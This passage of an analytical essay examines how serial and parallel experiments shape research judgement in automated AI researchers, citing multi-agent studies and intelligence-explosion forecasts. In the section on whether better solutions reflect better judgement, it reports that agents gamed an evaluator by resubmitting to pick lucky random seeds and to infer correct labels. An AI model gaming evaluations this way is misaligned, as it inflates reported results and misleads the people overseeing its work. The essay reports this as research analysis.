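Cheaper tests favour larger rounds of experiments, while faster tests favour smaller rounds because they shorten the wait for each result. Loch and colleagues recount that when new methods reduced the cost of making and testing chemical compounds, drug companies went from testing 5 to 10 at a time to testing hundreds or thousands. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory that buys more GPUs of the same kind should run more experiments in each round, and one that finds a way to finish each experiment sooner should run more of them in sequence.

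The effect of noise is less clear. In a 1999 working paper, Loch and colleagues argue that unreliable tests favour parallel testing, because the engineer learns less from each round and has to wait through more of them, but they state the opposite in the abstract of the published article. Repeats of one experiment with different random seeds are a simpler case, because a laboratory that knows it will need all of them can run them together and lose nothing.

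Parallel work also costs less when the parts of a design are independent. If a laboratory can judge ten tokenisers and ten optimisers separately, it needs 20 tests and can run them all at once. If the best optimiser depends on the tokeniser, there are 100 combinations. Loch and colleagues find that the expected cost of testing grows less than proportionally with the number of parts when the parts are independent, and exponentially when every part affects every other.

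### The slope when some experience is parallel

In most of these models, an extra round and an extra experiment within a round have different effects, so an experience curve for judgement should count them separately. Let R be the number of rounds and W the number of experiments in each, so that n = R·W, and suppose that

J = c·R^s·W^p

Here c is a constant, s is the exponent for serial experience and p the exponent for parallel experience. This form is an assumption, chosen because it reduces to the ordinary experience curve when s = p. Taking logarithms gives

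ln J = ln c + s·ln R + p·ln W

Suppose that a share q of the growth in ln n comes from additional rounds, and the rest from wider ones. When ln n rises by 1, ln R rises by q and ln W by 1 − q. The exponent that an observer would measure against n is therefore

b = q·s + (1 − q)·p

If s is 0.3 and p is 0.1, which are also assumptions, sixteen times as many experiments have the following effects:

| How the experiments grow | Measured exponent | Judgement multiplies by |
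|---|---|---|
| 16 times as many rounds | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| 4 times as many rounds, each 4 times as wide | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Rounds 16 times as wide | 0.10 | 1.32 |

All three laboratories learn in the same way and have run the same number of experiments. Their measured exponents differ only because they scheduled the experiments differently.

Neither s nor p is likely to be constant over a wide range. In the search for the bug, widening a round helped less the wider it already was, which corresponds to a falling p. In the bandit problem, splitting the same trials into more rounds helped a great deal at first and then hardly at all, so the gap between s and p shrank almost to nothing. The value of p also depends on how often copies share results. If k copies that exchange results m times learn k^(m/(m+1)) times as fast as one, and judgement grows with that learning as it does with serial experience,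 then p is s·m/(m+1). With s at 0.3, p would be 0.15 for copies that exchange results once and 0.26 for copies that do so seven times. A p of 0.1 is pessimistic by that standard, though a bandit problem is easier to divide than most research.

Parallel work can make judgement grow faster per month but more slowly per experiment. Suppose a laboratory runs one experiment a week and has completed 50 after its first year. If it continues at that rate, it will have completed 100 after the second year, and its judgement will have risen by 23%, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. If it instead runs 31 experiments a week in the second year, it will have completed 1,600, an average of 16 per round. Its judgement will have risen by 62%, since 2^0.3 × 16^0.1 is 1.62.

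The laboratory improves much more with the wider rounds, but the exponent measured against n falls from 0.30 to 0.14 because only one of the five doublings in n came from extra rounds. A reader who saw only the curve against n might conclude that the laboratory had become worse at learning from its experiments. With only the curve against time, the same reader might expect the faster improvement to continue, but the laboratory would have to keep widening its rounds to repeat it.

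### How latency limits the number of rounds

A laboratory can always add copies, but it cannot add rounds without limit. If T is the calendar time available and L is the latency, meaning the time from designing an experiment to understanding its result, then

R ≤ T/L

Copies rarely start and finish together, so in practice R is the length of the longest chain of experiments in which the researcher designed each one after seeing the results of the last. Automated researchers can shorten the part of L spent writing code and analysing results. To shorten the training run itself, they have to make it smaller or speed it up, and they may learn less from a smaller run about the models that matter.

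If s is 0.3 and p is 0.1, halving the latency and spreading the same total number of experiments over twice as many rounds raises judgement by 15%. Doubling the number of experiments in each round raises it by only 7%.

Latency also determines how much the thousand copies in the earlier example could gain on the human researcher. She ran 2,000 experiments over twenty years, two a week, which makes about 1,000 rounds of two. The width of her rounds never changed, so a study of her career would measure s, or 0.3. Applied to the copies, who run 500 times as many experiments in a year, that exponent predicts 6.5 times her judgement. The table shows what the formula with separate exponents predicts for the same million experiments, if the copies share every result and use as many rounds as the latency allows:

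| Latency | Rounds in a year | Experiments per round | Judgement compared with hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 105,120 | 10 | 4.7 times |
| One day | 365 | 2,740 | 1.5 times |
| One week | 52 | 19,231 | The same |
| One month | 12 | 83,333 | 0.8 times |

The copies are far ahead of her if their experiments take five minutes, and slightly behind if they take a month. These figures assume that a five-minute experiment teaches as much as a month-long one, so the first row overstates the copies' lead. They also depend on the invented values of s and p. If the two were equal, latency would not matter and the human exponent would apply unchanged.

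An exponent from industry may be no safer to apply to research. In *You can't skip exploration*, Sourbut speculates that Wright's law holds best where organisations already choose experiments and learn from them about as well as they can, so that progress depends mainly on how many they run. If so, the aircraft exponent of 0.32 mostly reflects the benefit of doing more, and is a poor guide to how much a researcher gains by waiting for one result before choosing the next experiment.

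A study could estimate s and p separately only if the number of rounds and the number of experiments per round had grown at different rates, either between laboratories or within one over time. Laboratories that log when each experiment started and when its result arrived already have most of the data they need to reconstruct both numbers.

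## How much parallel copies add when they share results

Nobody has estimated separate exponents for serial and parallel experience in research judgement. The nearest evidence comes from economists' studies of how much one group of industrial workers gains from another's experience, and from studies of AI agents working on the same problem in groups. The industrial studies measure learning but cover few groups. The agent studies cover up to a hundred copies, but most of these studies measure the best solution found, which can improve even if no copy learns anything lasting.

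### Experience that passes between shifts, stores and firms

A factory that adds a second shift comes close to copying itself, since new people use the same machines to make the same product. Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991), in *Organizational Learning Curves*, found that a substantial part of one plant's experience, but not all of it, carried over when it made this change. Once both shifts were running, each gained only part of what the other learned. Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, point out that such measurements are evidence about where an organisation keeps its knowledge, because a new shift would start with whatever is in the machines and procedures but not with what is only in the existing workers' heads.

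A new copy of an AI model starts with more knowledge than a second shift of workers does, because it has the same weights as every other copy. What a copy learns afterwards stays in its own context and notes until someone passes it on, and organisations often fail to pass on what their members learn. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple) followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores belonged to one franchise but had ten different owners. Unit costs fell as the stores gained experience, and stores also benefited from the experience of others with the same owner, but not from that of stores with different owners.

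In some industries, firms learn from their competitors' experience. Irwin and Klenow (1994) estimated that a semiconductor maker learned three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of another firm's. Thornton and Thompson (2001) concluded that spillovers in wartime shipbuilding may have raised productivity more than conventional learning did. These findings are compatible because a producer's rivals together usually make far more than it does.

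The same arithmetic applies to copies. Let θ be the value of another copy's experiment relative to one's own, so that a copy's effective experience is

own experiments + θ × other copies' experiments

In the earlier example, a thousand copies each ran about 1,000 experiments in a year, and a human researcher had run 2,000 in her career. With the aircraft exponent of 0.32, one copy's judgement compares with hers as follows:

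| θ | Effective experience of one copy | Judgement compared with hers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7.4 times |
| 1/3 | 334,000 | 5.2 times |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 1.7 times |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.8 times |

Even if pooling lost two thirds of the value of every experiment, the copies would keep most of their advantage. But the formula assumes that each copy learns something the others don't. If a hundred copies run the same experiment, even perfect pooling gives them little more information than running it once.

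### Eight agents with a shared record

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested groups of up to eight agents on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model. Each agent had its own GPU, and each run lasted 72 hours. A central program stored every solution with its score. Whenever an agent was free, the program gave it an earlier solution to improve, usually a high-scoring one, or occasionally two to combine. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the agents' solutions beat:

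| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight, without shared results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Four, with shared results | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight, with shared results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Eight agents that shared nothing were well ahead of a single agent at first but levelled off at about the same score. Eight that shared results finished 11 points higher. However, the agents in the no-sharing group also started again after each submission with no memory of what they had just tried. The 11-point difference may therefore come partly from agents remembering their own work, and this comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of sharing results.

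The eight sharing agents also did better than one agent with the same total GPU time. After three hours they had used 24 GPU-hours and scored 59.9, while the single agent scored 56.8 after 24 hours. That gap could be noise, since each average has a standard error of almost four points, but it grew to 7.5 points by 144 GPU-hours.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues summarise the runs with a formula for the percentile P reached by N agents after t hours:

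P = 100·g/(g + 1), where g = α·log(γt + 1)·log(βN + 1)

The fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, with logarithms to base 10. The quantity g is the number of competitors the agents beat for each one they don't, so g = 3 corresponds to the 75th percentile.

To compare the value of agents and hours, we can ask by what percentage g rises when either increases by 1%. These elasticities are

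βN/[(βN + 1)·ln(βN + 1)] for agents

γt/[(γt + 1)·ln(γt + 1)] for hours

With eight agents at 24 hours, the two elasticities are 0.26 and 0.24. If every agent runs experiments at a steady rate, more hours allow longer chains of experiments and more agents allow more chains at once, so the elasticities correspond to s and p. They are almost equal, which suggests that an extra agent-hour helps about as much whether it comes from adding an agent or running longer. For a single agent at 24 hours, the elasticity for agents is 0.47, so the second agent adds much more than the ninth.

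The near-equality at eight agents depends on the formula, though. The formula predicts that going from four agents to eight raises the 24-hour score by 4.1 points and the 72-hour score by 3.6. In the measurements, the 24-hour score rose by 0.6 points and the 72-hour score fell by 0.5. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the data are compatible with the formula but also with no benefit from the last four agents.

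Hambardzumyan and colleagues also derive the best number of agents for a fixed budget of C = N·t GPU-hours:

N = √(γC/β)

Under the formula, the best use of 192 GPU-hours is ten agents running for 19 hours. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget, so four times the budget calls for twice as many. The square root follows from the formula whatever the data are, because the number of agents N and the running time t enter through the same function, and the product of the two logarithms is largest when γt = βN. The runs determine only the ratio γ/β, which isn't stable. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues refitted the formula to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, γ fell to 0.481, which would reduce the best number of agents for 192 GPU-hours from ten to four. The refitted formula is also about nine points too low for eight agents at three hours and four points too high at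 72 hours, so neither ten nor four is a reliable guide to how many agents to run.

### Ten teams of ten

A laboratory with a hundred copies can run them separately, put them all in one team or divide them into several teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices on 12 tasks, including writing GPU code, completing formal proofs and locating a source of groundwater pollution. Every agent ran on the same small model, Qwen3.8-27B, usually for 12 hours. Members of a team could post notes and code on a shared forum, but nobody assigned them work. In every arrangement, the result was the best solution any agent found.

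Ten teams of ten beat a hundred lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. The table shows four of the tasks:

| Task | One agent, average | Best of 10 lone agents | One team of 10, average | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes in a graph | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Completing formal proofs | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
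| Locating groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Speeding up a language model's decoding | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The fairest way to measure pooling here is to compare one team of ten with the best of ten lone agents, because both use the same number of agent-hours. The team did better on 8 of the 12 tasks. In the proof task, agents could build on lemmas that others had already proved, and the average team beat the best of a hundred lone agents. In the decoding task, most attempts failed completely, so the agents had little worth sharing.

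Wang and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Suppose the scores of teams of size k follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A budget of B agents pays for B/k teams, and the expected score of the best one is

μ + σ·a

where a is the expected maximum of B/k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Sharing raises μ, but larger teams mean fewer draws and so a smaller a. In the graph task, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or 81.7. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score 92.1. The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Across all 12 tasks, the model picked the right winner nine times. It did worst where scores were far from normal, for example because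 many runs had failed.

A single team of a hundred has only one draw, so it relies on a high mean. Wang and colleagues ran such teams on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat them on all four, by 8 to 30%. Teams of a hundred also scored lower than teams of 64 on every task. The pooling formula with θ cannot explain this, because in it more copies always add experience. Copying may be the reason. In one smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes, and if a large team does this, everyone is soon working on one idea. But Wang and colleagues ran each large team only once or twice, and the teams' forum index showed only the newest posts and unread ones, so poor access to old results could also have hurt them.

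Sharing results helped a stronger model less. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led at every budget on three of eight tasks, tied with lone agents on three, and did worse on two. On one of those two, both groups eventually reached the maximum score.

### Duplicated work

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues observed this in nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents at Anthropic (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents had to train a strong model using labels from a much weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000.

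Each of these agents had received a different, loosely described research direction. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigned directions, which improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. They sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and found that the undirected agents had quickly concentrated on a few, such as training a model on its own predictions. Since both groups had nine agents, the comparison shows how much different starting points helped, but not how one agent would have done with 800 hours.

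Agents that share notes can still duplicate each other's work. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of an existing system whose agents chose their own experiments and posted their findings. Two agents added the same feature to the same program and got the same score. They then both worked on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it.

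Zhang and colleagues instead built a system in which one agent, the Advisor, reads a summary of all the results and assigns a different experiment to each of several Workers. To test whether this helps, they continued saved runs for another 100 million tokens with and without the assignments. Without assignments, the agents made 10% to 84% less progress, depending on the task and the starting point. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens.

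More sharing can also slow progress. When Zhang and colleagues let every Worker read the full record and everyone else's current solution, progress fell in each of their comparisons. In a full-length run on a task to speed up a program, the resulting program took 1,336 processor cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 when each Worker saw only its own assignment and results. In informal trials by Wen and colleagues, however, agents did best with all the findings in their own working folders. These agents had no Advisor and had to decide for themselves what to try, so they may have had more use for the full record.

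A manager can also make a team worse. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned all the work and collected the reports, teams of ten did worse than ten agents working alone on all three tasks tested. Workers had to wait for the manager and learned from each other only through it.

With good assignments, a group may lose nothing by working in parallel. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed budget of one billion tokens among 1, 3, 7 or 15 Workers on the program-speeding task. The final results were practically equal, at 1,109, 1,112, 1,113 and 1,107 cycles, but the run took 98 hours with one Worker and 15 hours with fifteen. After a quarter of the budget, seven Workers were 337 cycles behind one, so a shorter study would have found that parallel work gave much worse results, though the gap later disappeared. On four large programming tasks, the best number of Workers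 varied from one to seven. Most of these results come from single runs, and some differences look more like luck than a trend. On a task to rewrite a program in Haskell, for example, the scores were 14.8, 45.2, 18.1 and 38.1.

Parallel workers can also all get stuck on the same idea. Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, gave Karpathy's autoresearch task to a single agent and to three workers with a coordinator that merged their successes. The single agent soon stopped improving. The workers found seven improvements in 50 rounds, helped by running up to four experiments per round, but they kept reducing the same setting, the width of a layer.

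### Why one long run does badly

Real agents often do worse with experiments in sequence than with the same number in parallel, though an ideal researcher never would. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with the best of four short runs that shared nothing and each had a quarter of the compute. The best short run had the higher average score on 9 of 13 research and engineering tasks, and the long run on only 3.

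Cai and colleagues found that agents tend to settle on one approach early and then refine it. Eight runs on the same task, with the same model and starting point, stopped improving at scores between 68 and 100. Cai and colleagues had a language model judge which solutions worked in similar ways, then mapped the solutions using its answers. Most runs stayed in one small region of the map, which they call an idea basin. More time does little for a run in a poor basin, but several runs are likely to land in different basins.

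Their remedy combines parallel and serial work. Four agents start separately, and the one with the best score continues alone. After a third and again after two thirds of the budget, the program makes four copies of the current files, gives each copy to an agent with an empty conversation, and later keeps the best. With scores scaled from 0 to 1 on each task, the averages at equal compute were:

| Method | Average score |
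|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 |
| Best of four independent runs | 0.54 |
| Repeated branching with a cleared conversation | 0.78 |

In a run on a shape-packing task, three of the four new agents kept refining the old solution. The fourth made a change 43 times as large as a typical step, moved to a different basin and finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

Clearing the conversation helped even without branching. On the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested this, a single run scored 0.45 normally and 0.55 when its conversation was periodically cleared but its files were kept. The number of agents was the same, so the gain came from dropping part of the agent's history. Some of the advantage of parallel copies therefore comes from a weakness of long runs, which better memory handling could reduce.

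Agents can also stop experimenting. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and 98% of the last 1,500 sessions used no tools. When the system restarted an agent, it restored the conversation in which the agent had decided to stop. On an experience curve drawn against time or tokens, the agents would appear to learn nothing from most of their experience, because the curve would include the period after they stopped experimenting.

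Running experiments in sequence still has value. The successful parallel systems all let later experiments build on earlier results, so they gain serial as well as parallel experience. In AIRA2, an agent predicting the properties of molecules added a second training target, and the score fell. The next agent to work on that solution read the logs and saw that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, while the model was still improving. It concluded that the idea was sound but the model was undertrained, trained a larger model for longer, and won a bronze medal. A group that chose all its experiments in advance would have recorded the second target as a failure. Wen and colleagues found that agents did much worse with specific ideas generated beforehand than with vague directions, partly because the agents could not redirect compute when early results were poor.

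The advantage of parallel runs also depends on how much their results differ. Cai and colleagues tested this on random logic puzzles whose difficulty they could vary. Results varied most when a model got about halfway from random guessing to the performance of a strong conventional solver. When a puzzle was easy or hopeless, all the runs had similar results, so extra copies would have added little.

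### Better solutions without better judgement

All of these comparisons score the best solution to one problem, which depends partly on luck. In the graph task, Wang and colleagues recorded the scores of lone agents halfway through their 12-hour runs. The average was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, so doubling the time added only 0.7 points. The better of two independent six-hour agents scored 57.6. These two agents shared nothing, so neither learned more than it would have alone. Given how widely the scores varied, the better of two random draws should be about 5.9 points above average, which accounts for the entire gain. Treating the score as a measure of judgement would therefore be misleading, because it would give parallel experience an exponent of 0.15 and serial experience only 0.02.

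Teams of two that shared results averaged 57.4 after six hours, about the same as the better of two lone agents, so sharing added nothing beyond the gain from taking the better of two separate runs. This is only one task, and the agents were pacing themselves for 12 hours, so they might have done better in the first six if that had been their limit.

A shared solution can also raise every agent's score without improving any agent's judgement. An agent that copies another agent's best program starts its next experiment with better code, but it may be no better at choosing which experiment to run. Only a test on new problems could show whether its judgement had improved. The studies of teams and branching runs included no such test, and Cai and colleagues designed their method to carry no memory from one task to the next.

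Wen and colleagues tested whether the agents' solutions worked elsewhere. One method discovered on chat data also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When they tried one of the best methods on a production model, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to select lucky random seeds or work out the correct labels. A score of 0.97 therefore overstates what the agents learned about the research problem. Wen and colleagues consider it "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". Diversity may be enough when every attempt gets a quick and reliable score. If evaluating an idea takes a year, a laboratory cannot try every idea and has to rely on someone's judgement of which to try.

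Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, come closer to measuring lasting experience, because they tested agents on questions that the agents had not practised. The questions came from GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that require reasoning and tools such as web search, so they don't involve designing experiments. Each agent worked through 20 practice questions, and a shared record combined the lessons of all the agents. Groups of two, four and eight agents then answered the same 60 new questions:

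| Agents | Practice attempts in total | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 80 | 47.2% |
| 8 | 160 | 55.0% |

Accuracy rises as roughly the 0.22 power of the number of agents. Each agent's own practice stayed the same length, so the total amount of practice doubled whenever the number of agents did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more practice, so the exponent cannot be taken as a value for p. One agent that practised on 160 questions in sequence might have done just as well, or better. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that more pooled experience helps, but not whether gathering it in parallel matters.

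The agents' practice also overlapped because they all drew from the same 105 questions. If they drew independently, two agents would have seen about 36 distinct questions between them, and eight agents about 86. The exponent is 0.36 when we measure experience in distinct questions instead of attempts. Both exponents are rough because there were only 60 test questions, but the difference between them comes entirely from how we count duplicated experience.

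In a separate test on 301 questions, Li and colleagues compared an agent's own experience with that of the group. The agent answered 48.2% correctly with no record of past work, 46.8% with only its own record, 50.8% with only the shared record and 52.2% with both. Chance could explain some of these small differences, but there is no sign that an agent gains more from its own experience than from other agents' experience. Semiconductor firms, by contrast, gained more from their own output than from other firms' output.

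## Experience and parallel copies in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting how fast automated researchers will improve AI requires estimating how much an extra copy of a researcher adds and how quickly the researchers' judgement improves. Most forecasters estimate the first with an equation from the economics of growth. Many ignore the second, and the best-developed forecast that includes judgement ties it to how capable the models are, not to how many experiments they have run.

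### The law of motion

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, gives it as

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ

where A is the efficiency of AI software, E is the research effort at a given moment and θ is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress 41% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same effort produces a growth rate 2^β times lower.

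Once AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, more efficient software lets more copies run, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows if it is less than 1.

The exponent λ resembles p, the exponent for parallel experience. If E researchers work for T years from a low starting point, Jones's law makes A proportional to

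E^(λ/β)·T^(1/β)

which has the same form as the equation for judgement with separate exponents for rounds and for experiments per round. Here λ is the ratio of the exponent for adding researchers to the exponent for adding years. But the quantity that grows is the quality of the software. The researchers in this law are no better at choosing experiments after thirty years than on their first day, and λ could be 1, with no duplicated work at all, without anyone's judgement improving. If real researchers did get better, an analyst who only counted heads would conclude that ideas were easier to find than they were, and would put β too low.

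Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which makes r an experience exponent for software. Forethought compares this relation to the industrial experience curve, but notes that the industrial curve measures experience by production and that people usually attribute it to learning by doing, not deliberate research.

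Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Epoch AI measures research effort by the number of tests the developers ran, and estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The program's efficiency therefore rose a little less than proportionally with testing, but the estimate cannot show whether the developers got better at proposing changes. For computer vision and three other kinds of software, the median estimates of r are above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin.

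Because E is a single number, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work a chip can support on those tasks. Progress on fixed compute keeps accelerating only if both grow fast enough, which happens in 49% of the simulations. If AI cannot yet choose good problems, running more copies of it doesn't make up for that. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

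### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats judgement as a separate variable, called research taste. In the forecast, AI first automates coding, then matches the taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without human help. In all three stages, research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput. Throughput depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments, with diminishing returns to both. Parallel copies add to coding labour, but by default a fourfold increase in that labour counts as only a twofold one.

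The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. An AI's taste rises roughly in proportion to its effective compute raised to the power m, where effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The formula does not include the number of experiments that the AI or its laboratory has run, so experiments improve taste only indirectly, by making the software more efficient. The AI Futures Project estimated how fast taste improves by looking at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on a variety of other measures.

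If m is large enough, better taste leads to better software, which leads to still better taste, and each doubling of the research speed-up from AI takes less time than the last, even without extra compute or coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in December 2025, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, but doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does not separate taste from software engineering in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It therefore offers the paper as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards.

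Sourbut argues that researchers build research taste through experiments, so he objects to treating it as a general ability that comes with a more capable model. An AI could get a head start from textbooks and expert interviews, but that knowledge would also become outdated. He also expects research to increase effective compute and the amount learned per experiment at different rates, partly because gains in effective compute are easier to verify.

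The formula could have fitted the past well even if Sourbut is right. If laboratories ran more experiments as effective compute grew, taste would have risen with effective compute whether compute or experiments caused the improvement. Industrial data make it similarly hard to separate the effects of experience and time. The two explanations lead to different forecasts when software improves quickly on a fixed stock of chips, as in a taste-only singularity, because effective compute would grow rapidly while the number of experiments might hardly change.

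The model also holds the distribution of research taste among human researchers fixed, so it leaves out any judgement they might gain by running more experiments with the help of coding agents.

### Putting TasteVal's trend into the model

Jaffe and Sherburn used the trend from their benchmark in place of the forecasters' estimate of how fast taste improves. They plotted each model's compute multiplier against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and has doubled every 4.6 points since. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, used parameters in August 2026 that imply a doubling about every 8 points. The table shows how the substitution changes his results. Superintelligence here means an AI that, at almost all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they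 are ahead of the median professional.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent trend will continue and that it applies to frontier research, although their tasks run on one GPU and have quick, reliable scoring. They also assume that skills they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. Models have so far improved mostly by tuning and adapting known methods, so progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. Progress could also be faster than extrapolated, because laboratories may not yet be training models specifically for taste, and the multiplier for parallel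 compute may be growing faster than the serial one that TasteVal measures.

The 95% interval for the trend runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling and includes Kokotajlo's value, so the benchmark does not show that his original estimate was wrong. The substitution also does not address Sourbut's objection, because it changes how fast taste rises with capability but keeps the assumption that capability drives taste.

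A second calculation uses a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep speeding up algorithmic progress on its own. They found that this requires research effort to rise by 15.4% per point on the capabilities index, and estimated the actual rise at about 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of taste. If taste doubles the effective amount of experimental compute every 4.6 points, it adds ln 2/4.6, or about 15%, per point. Progress then sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to researcher quality, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

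### A ceiling on simultaneous research

Under Jones's law, adding researchers always speeds up progress. With λ at 0.5, going from a thousand researchers to a million makes progress 32 times as fast, and another thousandfold increase makes it 32 times faster again. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test several improvements one after another.

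He proposes instead that effective research input is either the raw input or the amount that current methods of dividing and combining work can use at once, whichever is smaller. If that limit were 10,000 researchers, and λ were still 0.5 for inputs below it, a million researchers would be only 3.2 times as fast as a thousand.

In AI research the ceiling has two causes. One is serial depth, since part of every training run must wait for earlier computations. More chips allow more runs at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each run. The other is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when copies replace people, because copies start with the same weights and can share code and logs without years of training.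 But they also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

What happens after automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

| Growth of the ceiling | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | The explosion that standard models predict |
| Slower than research input, but faster than the technological frontier | An explosion, but a slower one |
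| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, without indefinite acceleration |

Trammell treats research taste as a separate channel because each copy could become a better researcher without more copies working at once. But if judgement comes from experiments, the channel is not fully separate, because serial depth would limit judgement too by limiting the number of rounds of experiments.

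To find the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed period helps separate the diminishing returns to parallel work from the growing difficulty of further progress. Wang and colleagues' teams of a hundred, which did worse than smaller teams, may have exceeded such a ceiling. Trammell's experiment would measure research output, so it would also need a test on new problems to show whether the agents' judgement had improved.

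### The case that progress survives fixed compute

Forethought argues that a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress on a fixed stock of chips, could happen despite limits on both compute and time. Past estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which probably helped researchers find better algorithms. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed. That range still allows an explosion, and Forethought suggests several ways to work around the shortage of compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can stand in for large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop uninformative runs early, and shift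 to work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts and tools.

The time needed to train each new model is the other obstacle. If training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a laboratory can use a factor of three of that gain to shorten training to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Forethought concludes that training time delays an explosion but does not prevent it, as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last.

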